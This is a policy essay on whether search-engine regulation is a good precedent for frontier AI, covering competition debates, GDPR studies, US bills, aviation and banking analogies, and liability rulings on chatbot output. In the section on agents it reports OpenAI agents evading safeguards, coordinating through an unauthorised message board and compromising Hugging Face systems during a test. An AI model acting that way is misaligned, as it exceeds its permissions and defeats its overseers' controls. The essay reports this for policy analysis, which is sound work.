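In 2023 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began a review of foundation models, the general-purpose models that chatbots and many other AI products run on. ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, replied that the market was too young. It compared studying competition among model developers that year to studying competition among search engines in 1996, when AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and Infoseek were popular. It advised the CMA to "go slow, not act now."

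The comparison is persuasive because all four of those engines lost. Google did not become a company until 1998. A regulator trying to protect competition in 1996 would have studied the wrong firms and might have written rules around their products that Google would then have had to follow.

The market for AI models has also been hard to forecast. Korinek and Vipra (2024) worry in *Concentrating Intelligence* that it will concentrate, yet their paper contains some of the best evidence for waiting to regulate. Their first draft, in September 2023, described OpenAI's GPT-4 as having a large lead. A year later, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard based on users' votes. The top model had about a 52% chance of beating the second on a given request, and a 57% chance of beating the fifth. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after he founded it.

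The light-touch camp also offers an explanation for why search grew where it did. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander argued that American judges and legislators changed the law around 2000 to help internet companies, much as nineteenth-century judges had changed the common law to help industry. His examples include Section 230 and the copyright safe harbours of 1998. European and Asian governments gave more weight to copyright owners and, to a lesser extent, to private individuals. Japan, for example, did not add a copyright exception for search engines until 2009.

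Chander's history fits badly with ITIF's advice, however. Congress passed Section 230 in February 1996, the year ITIF uses as its example of regulating too early. Congress legislated in the industry's favour without waiting to see how the internet would develop, and the law is still in force thirty years later with few changes. So the two camps disagree about the content of early law as much as about its timing, and anyone who proposes a legal shield for AI developers is also proposing to act early.

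### Did the safe harbours cause the growth?

The safe harbours probably helped, but there is little evidence that they caused the growth. All four engines that ITIF names were online before Section 230 became law, so the law cannot explain why they started.

The countries Chander compares differ in much besides their law, which weakens the comparison. The United States also had more venture capital, strong universities near the companies and a huge market in one language. The EU adopted safe harbours for hosting in 2000 and still produced no search engine on Google's scale. South Korea and China had stricter law but produced Naver and Baidu, which each led their home market for years, although Google's withdrawal from mainland China in 2010 helped Baidu. Google won most of the European market under European law. Strict rules evidently did not stop people from running search engines, though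 they may have influenced where founders chose to start them.

A 2008 US appeals court ruling provides better evidence. The court held that a cable company did not infringe copyright by letting customers record programmes on its servers. In *The Impact of Copyright Policy Changes on Venture Capital Investment in Cloud Computing Companies*, the economist Josh Lerner (2011) compared investment in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated that it brought US cloud companies between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra investment in two and a half years. The study is about copyright and cloud storage, not search, but it supports a modest version of Chander's claim, that investors respond when a legal risk disappears.

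Frontier model developers probably don't need the same help. Investors funded the leading developers without a liability shield. Microsoft, for example, put a total of $11 billion into OpenAI, according to Korinek and Vipra, when no court had ruled that Section 230 covers a model's own words. A shield might matter more to a small company that builds a medical or legal product on someone else's model, because one lawsuit could bankrupt it.

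### Shields and state laws in Congress

In the United States the light-touch camp has asked for protection from lawsuits and for a federal bar on state AI laws.

The clearest proposal for a liability shield is the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents describing the model and its instructions, and keep them current. It would lose the protection for reckless or wilful misconduct. These conditions make the bill more like the copyright safe harbours than Section 230, which sets almost none.

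Congress has not enacted the RISE Act, and newer bills would instead increase developers' liability. In October 2026, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy proposed making developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The same month, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

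The idea of barring state laws has lasted longer, but its supporters have had to scale it back. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Republicans were circulating new language by November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft with a three-year bar on state regulation of model development. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

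Seven weeks later the two sponsors replaced the draft with the narrower FRONTIER Act. The bill would bar states from adding their own requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier safety laws as the targets. States would keep their generally applicable laws, which would ordinarily include negligence law, so the bill contains no liability shield. Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version, according to Capitol Releases.

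The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte makes a light-touch argument for the bill, saying it would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", but the bill would also impose substantial federal duties. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days, and a developer that defied the order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation. Senate negotiators have discussed a similar trade. Their draft would override state laws, but it would also require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

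Neither proposal is close to passing. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the House bill after its referral to committee on 23 July, and the senators had published no text by mid-September. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Rijo's *Democrats win Congress* (2026) reports that the Democratic victory in November also upset Republican plans to override state laws.

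### The act-early argument

A researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drew the opposite lesson in Time in 2024, arguing for early regulation because a court that punishes a monopolist years later cannot bring back competitors that never got started. The article appeared just after a US judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. Google made its first agreement with Apple in 2005, but the Justice Department did not sue until 2020, and remedies and appeals were still to come after the 2024 ruling. By then, the judge found, Google's payments for default placement had reduced rivals' incentive to invest in search.

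The camp that favours early regulation watches the contracts developers sign, because problems show up late in market shares. The Time essay points to cloud partnerships, in which a developer agrees to use Google's, Amazon's or Microsoft's computers, sometimes exclusively, in return for money and computing credits. It also reports that five large technology firms bought at least 89 AI companies in a decade, many of them young. Korinek and Vipra describe a newer method. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence, which gave it much of what an acquisition would have, without a formal takeover. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

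Korinek and Vipra give the economic reason to expect concentration. Training a frontier model costs an enormous amount once, while serving one more customer costs little, so the developer with the most customers can spread the expense most widely. They warn of "market tipping", in which one firm's lead keeps growing until rivals cannot catch up. In 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs, and OpenAI had cut the cost of producing text by 92% in under 18 months. Korinek and Vipra accept that competition was fierce, but they point out that if the eventual rewards are vast, it makes sense for companies to race to become the incumbent. Low prices during such a race would be weak evidence of what prices will be afterward, and so weak support for light-touch regulation.

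Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, drew on a longer stretch of internet history to argue for regulating early. In her 2023 New York Times essay, *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, she argued that the dominance of a few internet firms after the mid-2000s resulted from policy choices, which officials could make differently this time. She worried that a handful of companies controlled the cloud services, data and computing power that AI startups need. She said existing competition and consumer law already applied and the agency should enforce it from the start, rather than asking Congress to wait or to write a special code.

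The CMA's first report, in September 2023, did not fully support either side. The CMA counted at least 160 foundation models released since 2018 and judged competition healthy for the time being. It also suggested that models might differ from search engines, which improve as more people use them because clicks show which results are good. The CMA saw little sign that popularity alone improved ChatGPT.

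In *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*, Cowen, Yakhno and Russell, two lawyers and a paralegal at a London firm, called the report too indecisive. They expected the authority's reassurance to become outdated quickly because OpenAI had just announced a marketplace for customised versions of its model, which they thought would lock customers in. They also quoted the economist Jason Furman, who wrote an influential review of digital competition for the UK government and had told Parliament that AI's need for data would entrench existing firms. They wanted dominant developers to share data, make their products work with competitors' products and stop bundling.

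The marketplace opened in January 2024, but Anthropic and Google still became close rivals of OpenAI, so that forecast was wrong. The hope that the DMA might help has more support, since the European Commission's July 2026 order makes chatbots with search eligible for Google's data.

### Would earlier action have kept search open?

People who favor acting early have to say when a regulator should have stepped in, and with what power. The obvious date is 2005, when Google signed the Apple deal, but the Justice Department would have had a weak case then. By the usual industry counts, Google handled fewer than half of US searches, and exclusive deals rarely break US antitrust law unless the company already has market power. By 2009, Google's share was 80%, according to the judge in the later trial. The department would then have had a much better case, but Google already had most of the users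 whose clicks improved its results.

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is easy to change, nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it, and by the time the effects are clear, changing it is expensive.

The European Commission opened its investigation of Google in 2010, ten years before the US suit, and fined the company billions of euros. Google still handles about nine in ten European searches, so starting a decade sooner was not enough by itself to end its dominance. But Google was already dominant when the Commission's cases began, and they concerned its shopping service and its terms for Android phones, so they provide little evidence about what action in 2005 would have done.

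Cowen and colleagues cite IBM as a success, arguing that US and European authorities made the company open its mainframe interfaces in the 1970s, which led to the personal computer and to firms such as Microsoft. The dates do not support this well. IBM released its personal computer in 1981, before the US government dropped its case in 1982 and before the European settlement in 1984. IBM did announce in 1969, the year the US government sued it, that it would sell software separately from its machines, and independent software firms gained a market as a result. Historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced that decision.

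Earlier action would probably have left Google with one or two stronger rivals, but it is less likely that search would have stayed as open as it was in 1996, because Google's advantage from having more users did not depend on the Apple contract alone. The argument for acting early on models is therefore strongest where a company is buying its position through contracts, and weaker where it is ahead without them.

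### What the GDPR studies show

Writers who favor light-touch regulation often argue that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, helped the large companies it was meant to restrain, and two careful studies support this claim.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics services, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, websites cut their use of these vendors for EU visitors by 15%. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

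The standard measure of market concentration is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. If a large vendor is on 60 websites and a small one is on 40, the index is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If the large vendor falls to 57 sites and the small one to 28, both have lost business, but their shares are now 67% and 33% and the index has risen to about 0.56. Concentration rose in a similar way in practice, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall increase had faded by the end of 2018, but it persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

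In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained share in advertising and analytics. Websites that the GDPR did not bind also cut back on their use of vendors. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and launches of new apps fell by half.

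These results are good evidence against rules that put similar paperwork and legal risk on firms of nearly every size. A large company can spread its legal costs over more customers, and a website owner worried about legal risk will prefer a well-known vendor. The results are poor evidence about regulating early, because the GDPR took effect after Google had dominated its markets for a decade.

They also provide little evidence about rules with a size threshold, such as the EU's duties for the largest platforms or most of the FRONTIER Act. That bill covers any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Annual audits would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Continuous outside assessment would apply above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A newcomer that spent heavily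 before it earned much would mainly have to publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents. The revenue and spending totals include affiliated companies, so a startup inside a larger group would get less relief.

Buyers might still prefer well-known names even if a threshold exempted small developers. A hospital choosing a model might trust a developer that an official assessor has examined over a smaller, unexamined one. If so, a rule aimed only at large firms would give them an official mark of quality along with the expense of complying. The GDPR studies could not test this, since small vendors had to comply too.

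### What each camp predicts

Both camps can find support in the new Congress. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that the threat of a presidential veto will push legislators towards light rules. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and a narrower override of state laws, to pass in the first few months of 2027. He thinks strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even without fault, may also be possible. His timetable looks optimistic because the president would still have to sign the bill. Under either forecast, frontier developers are unlikely to get general immunity from lawsuits before 2029, and light-touch advocates will probably have to settle for a federal law that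 replaces some state safety rules but still allows ordinary lawsuits.

The light-touch camp predicts that newcomers will displace today's market leaders without government help. If 2023 corresponds to 1996, then 2031 corresponds to 2004, when Google went public and the four search engines on ITIF's list had faded. ITIF's comparison would hold up if at least one of the three largest developers by model revenue in 2031 was outside the top three in 2026. It would fail if the top three were the same and their combined share had grown.

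Those who favor regulating late also predict that strict rules will raise market concentration. The EU's data rules for Google and its duties for ChatGPT both take effect in January 2027, and both apply only to large firms. If small European chatbot companies lose more market share to the designated firms over the following two years than similar companies lose elsewhere, the pattern seen after the GDPR, when concentration rose, will have extended to rules that exempt small firms.

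The act-early camp predicts that new companies will be unable to reach the frontier without a very wealthy backer. Korinek and Vipra noted that xAI's rise showed the market was open to "someone willing to spend the requisite sum", but few people can spend what Musk did. The prediction would be wrong if, by the end of 2029, a new company reached the frontier without large investments from a cloud provider, a chip maker or a billionaire owner. The camp also expects that, as with the Apple deal, a ruling in any antitrust case over the cloud partnerships will come only after the partnerships have determined which developers lead.

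## The view that search is the wrong precedent for frontier AI

Many AI safety researchers think search is the wrong industry to learn from, though both sides of the argument about timing assume it is the right one. Search law deals with whether the information a company shows the public is false, private, copied or unfairly ranked. These researchers worry more about what a frontier model can do, such as break into a hospital's computers or help someone make a pathogen. Some of that danger exists before the public has used the model.

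Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for this view in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may not know what it has built. They also argued that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that abilities spread through publication, theft or imitation. They proposed safety standards, registration and enforcement powers, possibly including licensing, with much of the work done before release.

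### Where search rules lose their grip

Most search law works after the harm is done. Someone complains, the engine removes a link, and perhaps a court awards damages. This is tolerable because one bad search result usually harms few people, and the harm can usually be repaired. An epidemic caused with a model's help could not be reversed this way. Lawsuits also deter less at that scale, because a company can't lose more than it has. A developer worth $200 billion would lose no more in lawsuits over a $2 trillion disaster than over a $200 billion one.

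Search engines also help people find dangerous information, and legislators have mostly tolerated this because the pages are public anyway. That makes search a useful baseline for the risk from AI models. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Hadfield (2026) suggests a rule that a model must not raise the risk of a bioweapon above its level with existing non-AI tools, which would include older search engines.

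Search law is harder to apply to models used only inside the company that develops them. The DSA's heaviest duties depend on how many people use a service, and a model that only employees use has no public users. But a developer's newest model may be helping to build the next one, which poses a risk that unreleased versions of Google Search never did. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

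AI agents take actions as well as write answers, so they can do damage without giving anyone information. According to the office of California state senator Scott Wiener, OpenAI's agents got around safeguards in 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that this happened during a test of the models' hacking ability. No customer had asked for it, and there was no false statement to correct or link to remove. Computer-crime and negligence law may still apply, but neither comes from search regulation.

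Google can remove a link from everyone's later search results, but a developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published or stolen. Anyone can download published weights and retrain the model to weaken its safeguards, and withdrawing the original file does not affect the copies.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided against general release, citing the model's large increase in capabilities in its safety report. The main worry was hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of the partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a statement that Anthropic wanted better safeguards before offering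 models of this class widely, and he thought the risks credible and the delay reasonable. Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

No search rule would have addressed this decision. Safe harbours concern other people's content, and the decision involved none. Delisting and notice and takedown apply only to material that is already available. Competition rules for search might even have worked against the decision, since they tend to widen access to a dominant firm's assets, and Glasswing restricted access to chosen companies. The nearest rule is in the DSA, which requires a designated service to assess risks to public security before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. But a model offered to a small group of organisations would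 never have enough users for designation.

The example also has a weakness. Anthropic made the decision itself, largely on its own evidence. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months later the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests. The US Commerce Department then used export controls to restrict Fable over a reported vulnerability. The Institute for Law & AI objected that such powers were not designed for anything like frontier AI.

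### Aviation, medicines, nuclear materials and banks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers aviation as a precedent. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wanted outside experts to test each powerful model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could then block or reverse a release, as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft.

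Medicines are also tested before sale, with the burden of proof on the company. But Amodei does not want AI regulation to be as slow. In the same essay, he complains that new drugs typically spend seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that candidates will fail.

The bigger difficulty with both precedents is scientific. Drug companies know how to run a clinical trial and interpret its statistics, but current methods of probing models for dangerous behaviour are largely ad hoc, according to Hadfield. Regulators also cannot take apart a developer's private frontier model the way they can buy a car and crash it. A certificate for a model would therefore be weaker evidence of safety than one for an aircraft.

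Nuclear law controls who may possess dangerous material, which makes it an attractive precedent for regulating model weights. A 2025 bill in Congress would have put the US Energy Department in charge of approving AI systems before sale, partly because of its experience with supercomputers and national security research, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Amodei thinks the nuclear comparison may become apt soon but would not regulate on that basis yet. The comparison fits poorly in one respect, because enriched uranium is scarce and detectable, while a thief can copy weights and leave the originals in place. Advanced chips are easier to track than weights.

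Banking is a precedent for supervising companies from the inside. US regulators station examiners at the largest banks because a failure can spread before outsiders notice it. Financial law also requires companies to register securities before offering them to the public, and Hadfield wants something similar for frontier models. With Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, she proposed in 2023 that developers tell a government registry how large a model is, what data and computing power they used, what tests they ran and which risks they know of. The information would stay confidential, and developers would not have to meet any safety standard to register. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so suspending its registration would quickly shut it out of the market.

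Governments could adopt her scheme without first settling how dangerous AI is. But it relies on buyers to enforce it, and a model used only by its developer has no buyers. She leaves open whether the checks should cover purely internal use.

### From disclosure to a speed limit

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Cuéllar wrote for the state's governor, took a position between search-style transparency and licensing. The group warned that AI could cause severe and possibly irreversible harm. It recommended published safety practices, outside assessment, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and California's frontier AI law later adopted several of these recommendations. One of the report's precedents was tobacco, whose makers knew more about the danger than they told the public. That history supports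 checking what companies disclose.

Amodei supported transparency laws at that stage because, he says, nobody knew precisely which risks to legislate against. By November 2026 he wanted far more. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for federal legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

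1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or put one to use internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block training and internal use as well as releases.
3. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement.
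5. Legislation would moderate how fast AI advances across the industry.

The first three have counterparts in aviation and banking, but the speed limit does not, because aircraft do not help build later aircraft. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model may help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, and The Straits Times attributes the difference to competitive and investor pressure. The company also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas.

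Anthropic's competitors partly agree. On the day Amodei published his principles, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that labs should prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. The GDPR studies give that worry some support. But the framework Anthropic proposed in June would have left out most small firms that customise models, because it covered only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). A better reason for suspicion is that Anthropic may lobby for weaker regulation than its chief executive's essays support. In October it reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that limited government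 action to imminent, catastrophic risks (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026).

Testing rules can also be weaker than they look. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that under one plan for mandatory evaluation, the government's evaluator could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the evaluator missed a deadline.

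### The case that AI is an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, whose effects took decades to arrive because people and institutions had to adapt. They argue that a model is not dangerous in the way plutonium is, because harm depends on how people use it. A model often lacks the context to identify harmful uses, since the same persuasive email could be used for marketing or fraud. They would therefore rather strengthen email filters than make the model refuse to write the email. They also worry that licensing would leave society dependent on a few companies.

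Narayanan adds that the outside world slows AI down. A travel-booking agent has to fail in real conditions before its makers can improve it, and people may not want to be the test subjects, as his interviewer puts it in Cotra and Narayanan, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*

Mythos Preview supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view more than their opponents admit, because Project Glasswing was largely an effort to repair vulnerable software, the kind of defence they recommend. However, those repairs depended on defenders getting the model first, so someone had to control its release. The Hugging Face incident is harder to reconcile with their view because the harm came during testing, when there were no customers to adapt slowly. Their argument is strongest for harms that need many people to adopt a product and weakest for an agent that already has network access.

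Even if they are right, search would not be the main precedent, because they would rely on the law of each field in which people use AI, such as medicine or finance. Search law would govern only the part of AI that answers the public's questions.

### Two kinds of rule for one company

An airline has to satisfy safety inspectors about its aircraft and consumer regulators about its advertisements, and the second duty doesn't replace the first. A frontier developer can likewise fall under search law for its chatbot and separate rules for its models.

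| Part of the business | Closest precedent | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Answers and links shown to the public | Search | Claims the model composes itself |
| Release of a new model | Aviation and medicines | No settled science of testing |
| Training and internal use | Bank supervision | Evaluators are still learning what to look for |
| Agents acting for customers | Company registration, with ordinary liability | One developer may run millions of agents |
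| Storage of weights | Nuclear materials | Copying leaves nothing missing |
| Publication of weights | None | Nobody can recall the copies |

Most frontier AI proposals include risk assessments and outside audits like the DSA's, so regulators can draw on experience with the DSA when they read a company's risk report or choose an auditor. But they cannot reuse the DSA's trigger, which is the number of users. That number is a sensible measure of a search engine's influence but a poor measure of the harm people could do by misusing a model.

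### Checking the argument against events

If Congress passes a frontier AI law by the end of 2028, it will probably cover models that a developer uses only internally. The federal draft of June 2026 already required large developers to explain how they decide on internal use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the law's duties instead began only at public release, as they do in search law, that would count against the view that search is the wrong precedent.

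The speed limit will probably fare worse. No country is likely to have a mandatory waiting period of 60 days or more in force by the end of 2028, because legislators have no older rules to copy and each government will fear slowing only its own companies.

Open-weight models will probably match Mythos Preview's hacking ability within the same period. If they then circulate for a year without contributing to a cyberattack costlier than NotPetya, the 2017 attack whose damage the White House put at $10 billion, Narayanan and Kapoor will have the stronger case on cybersecurity. An attack on that scale using such a model would greatly strengthen the case for controls before release.

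## Who answers for false or harmful output?

Search remains the closest precedent for what a chatbot tells the public, and the oldest question in search law is who is liable when that information does harm. Usually whoever wrote the page was liable and the search engine was not, on conditions that differed between countries. Courts are now deciding how much of that protection remains when the engine's own software writes the text. German judges have ruled most strongly against developers. In the United States, OpenAI has won one important case and Google has lost the first round of another, but neither country's highest court has ruled on the question.

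### The three safe harbours

The core provision of Section 230 stops courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". The law defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". A company that helps create a statement is therefore an information content provider for that statement, so the provision does not protect the company from liability for it.

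Almost every website alters what its users post, if only by trimming it to fit the page. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered how much a site can contribute to users' content before it loses legal protection for it. Roommates.com, a site for people looking to share a home, made users state their sex and family status in drop-down menus. The court held that the site had contributed materially to unlawful housing discrimination. The site lost its protection for the menus but kept it for a blank box where users wrote whatever they liked. In *Defamation by chatbot*, Krista Baughman (2026) rests her argument against protecting AI output largely on this material-contribution test. She represents the activist Robby Starbuck in his suit against Google.

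Colin O'Kroley's case shows how far the test favoured search engines. He searched for his own name and found a snippet in which the words "indecency with a child" were followed by the title of a lawsuit of his that had nothing to do with children. Google's software had joined two neighbouring entries from a list of Texas cases. O'Kroley sued Google for $19.2 trillion and lost. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Google had shortened and formatted someone else's text without contributing materially to its content.

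Section 230 does not cover intellectual property, so search engines needed separate protection from copyright claims. Section 512(d) of the US Copyright Act protects a service that links to infringing material only if it does not know of the infringement or of facts that make it apparent, and does not profit directly from infringement it can control. The service must also remove the link promptly once the copyright owner sends a proper notice that identifies the work and the link. Perfect 10, which published nude photographs, sent Google many notices and then sued. In 2010 a federal judge in Los Angeles found most of the notices defective. Some consisted of a spreadsheet and discs full of images, which left Google to work out which link infringed which photograph.

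The EU exempts a host from liability for unlawful content if the host does not know of it or removes it promptly on finding out, a rule now in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act. In 2010, after Louis Vuitton sued Google for letting advertisers appear beside searches for its brand names, the EU Court of Justice held that the exemption applies only if the host's role is neutral, which it described as technical, automatic and passive. Google did not lose the exemption by taking payment or by matching advertisements to queries. But the Court said that any part Google played in drafting an advertisement's text would be relevant, and left national courts to examine that. The Court presumably had human copywriters in mind, but of all the search rulings, this remark comes closest to describing a generated answer.

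### One accusation in three forms

German courts have ruled on roughly the same accusation when it appeared as a link, an autocomplete suggestion and an AI Overview, so we can compare how they treat each product. The courts start by distinguishing direct from indirect "interferers", as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* A direct interferer causes the harm itself, while an indirect interferer contributes to someone else's wrong, as a search engine does when it lists an unlawful page. A court can order either one to stop without finding it at fault.

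Suppose a former customer writes on a forum that the Munich publisher whose name Google's software paired with "scam" tricks people into subscriptions, and Google lists the page. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice ruled against plaintiffs who wanted Google to drop links to forum posts that insulted them. Under that ruling, Google would have to act only if the publisher sent a specific complaint and the violation was clear at first sight. It is rarely clear at first sight whether a customer knowingly signed up for a magazine, so the link would probably stay. The publisher could still sue the customer.

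In a 2013 case, Google's autocomplete suggestions after a businessman's name included the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that these were Google's own suggestions, because its program built the word combinations out of users' queries, and that this went beyond a technical, automatic and passive role. But Google had to act only once it knew that a suggestion might be unlawful.

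On 28 May 2026, the Munich court held Google liable as a direct interferer, the stricter category of liability, for an accusation made in an AI Overview (LG München I, 2026). It ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and refused to confine the order to Germany.

### The Munich court's reasons

Google argued that the overview automatically displayed other people's information, and that the links made this clear to users. The judges answered that the text did more than repeat its sources. It sorted the material under headings that no source used and added claims of its own, including that the publisher kept changing its name to hide its tracks.

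They also found that Google could have checked the text against the linked pages but had not done so, even after the publisher complained on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process a complaint sent to that email address and directed the publisher to an online form. 22 days later, it asked for more information.

The 2018 ruling protected search engines partly because the web would be unusable without them. The Munich judges held that nobody needs an overview in that way, because the list of links already makes the web usable.

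Finally, they considered what would happen if Google had to act only on obvious violations. The publisher had no other author to sue, so it would have had no remedy for any invented claim that took some investigation to disprove.

Of these reasons, necessity is the most likely to weaken, since people may come to depend on generated answers as they did on lists of links, and a search page that offered only generated answers would be hard to call optional. Checking an overview against its sources works well for catching invented claims, but does little when the overview faithfully repeats a falsehood, because the two would match. An answer from training alone has no source pages to check, so the argument from the gap in protection matters more there.

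Google also argued that the text was opinion, which the German constitution protects even when it is harsh or poorly reasoned. The court agreed that "known for dubious business practices" was an opinion. But the opinion rested on a false connection to other firms, and the judges gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it was nobody's conviction. The judges accepted that Google can invoke freedom of expression in principle, so ASIS overstated the ruling when it reported that AI statements have no free-speech protection.

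The ruling only partly favored the publisher. According to PPC Land (2026), Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and customer reviews were not enough. But the publisher had to disprove the milder claim that it worked with a debt collector, and it failed to do so. The court also declined to ban a statement that readers could only infer from the text.

### Other German rulings and the road to the federal court

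Vetrugno counts three other German decisions that point the same way. In September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that Google could be liable under competition law for a false overview, but the surgeon who sued lost because the text turned out not to be false. Two weeks later a Hamburg court applied personality rights to a false claim generated by xAI's chatbot Grok about how the campaign group Campact was funded. On 12 May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno calls this convergence, but the sample is small and only the Munich court discussed the search precedents at length.

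The Hamm case matters more than its subject suggests because it can go directly to Germany's federal judges. The Munich publisher asked for an interim injunction, and such cases end at the higher regional court. Google's appeal can therefore reverse the Munich ruling, but it can't produce a federal precedent unless the parties also fight a full lawsuit. If the federal judges decide the Hamm case purely as a matter of unfair competition, however, they may say little about reputation.

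### The American defamation cases

American plaintiffs have a harder task than the Munich publisher had. They usually seek damages, which require proof of fault, whereas a German court can order a company to stop without that proof.

OpenAI was the first developer to get a judgment, in Georgia in May 2025. Fred Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host who was not a party to the suit, had embezzled from the foundation. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, Riehl was a board member of the foundation and Walters a spokesman for it, and Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the answer was wrong.

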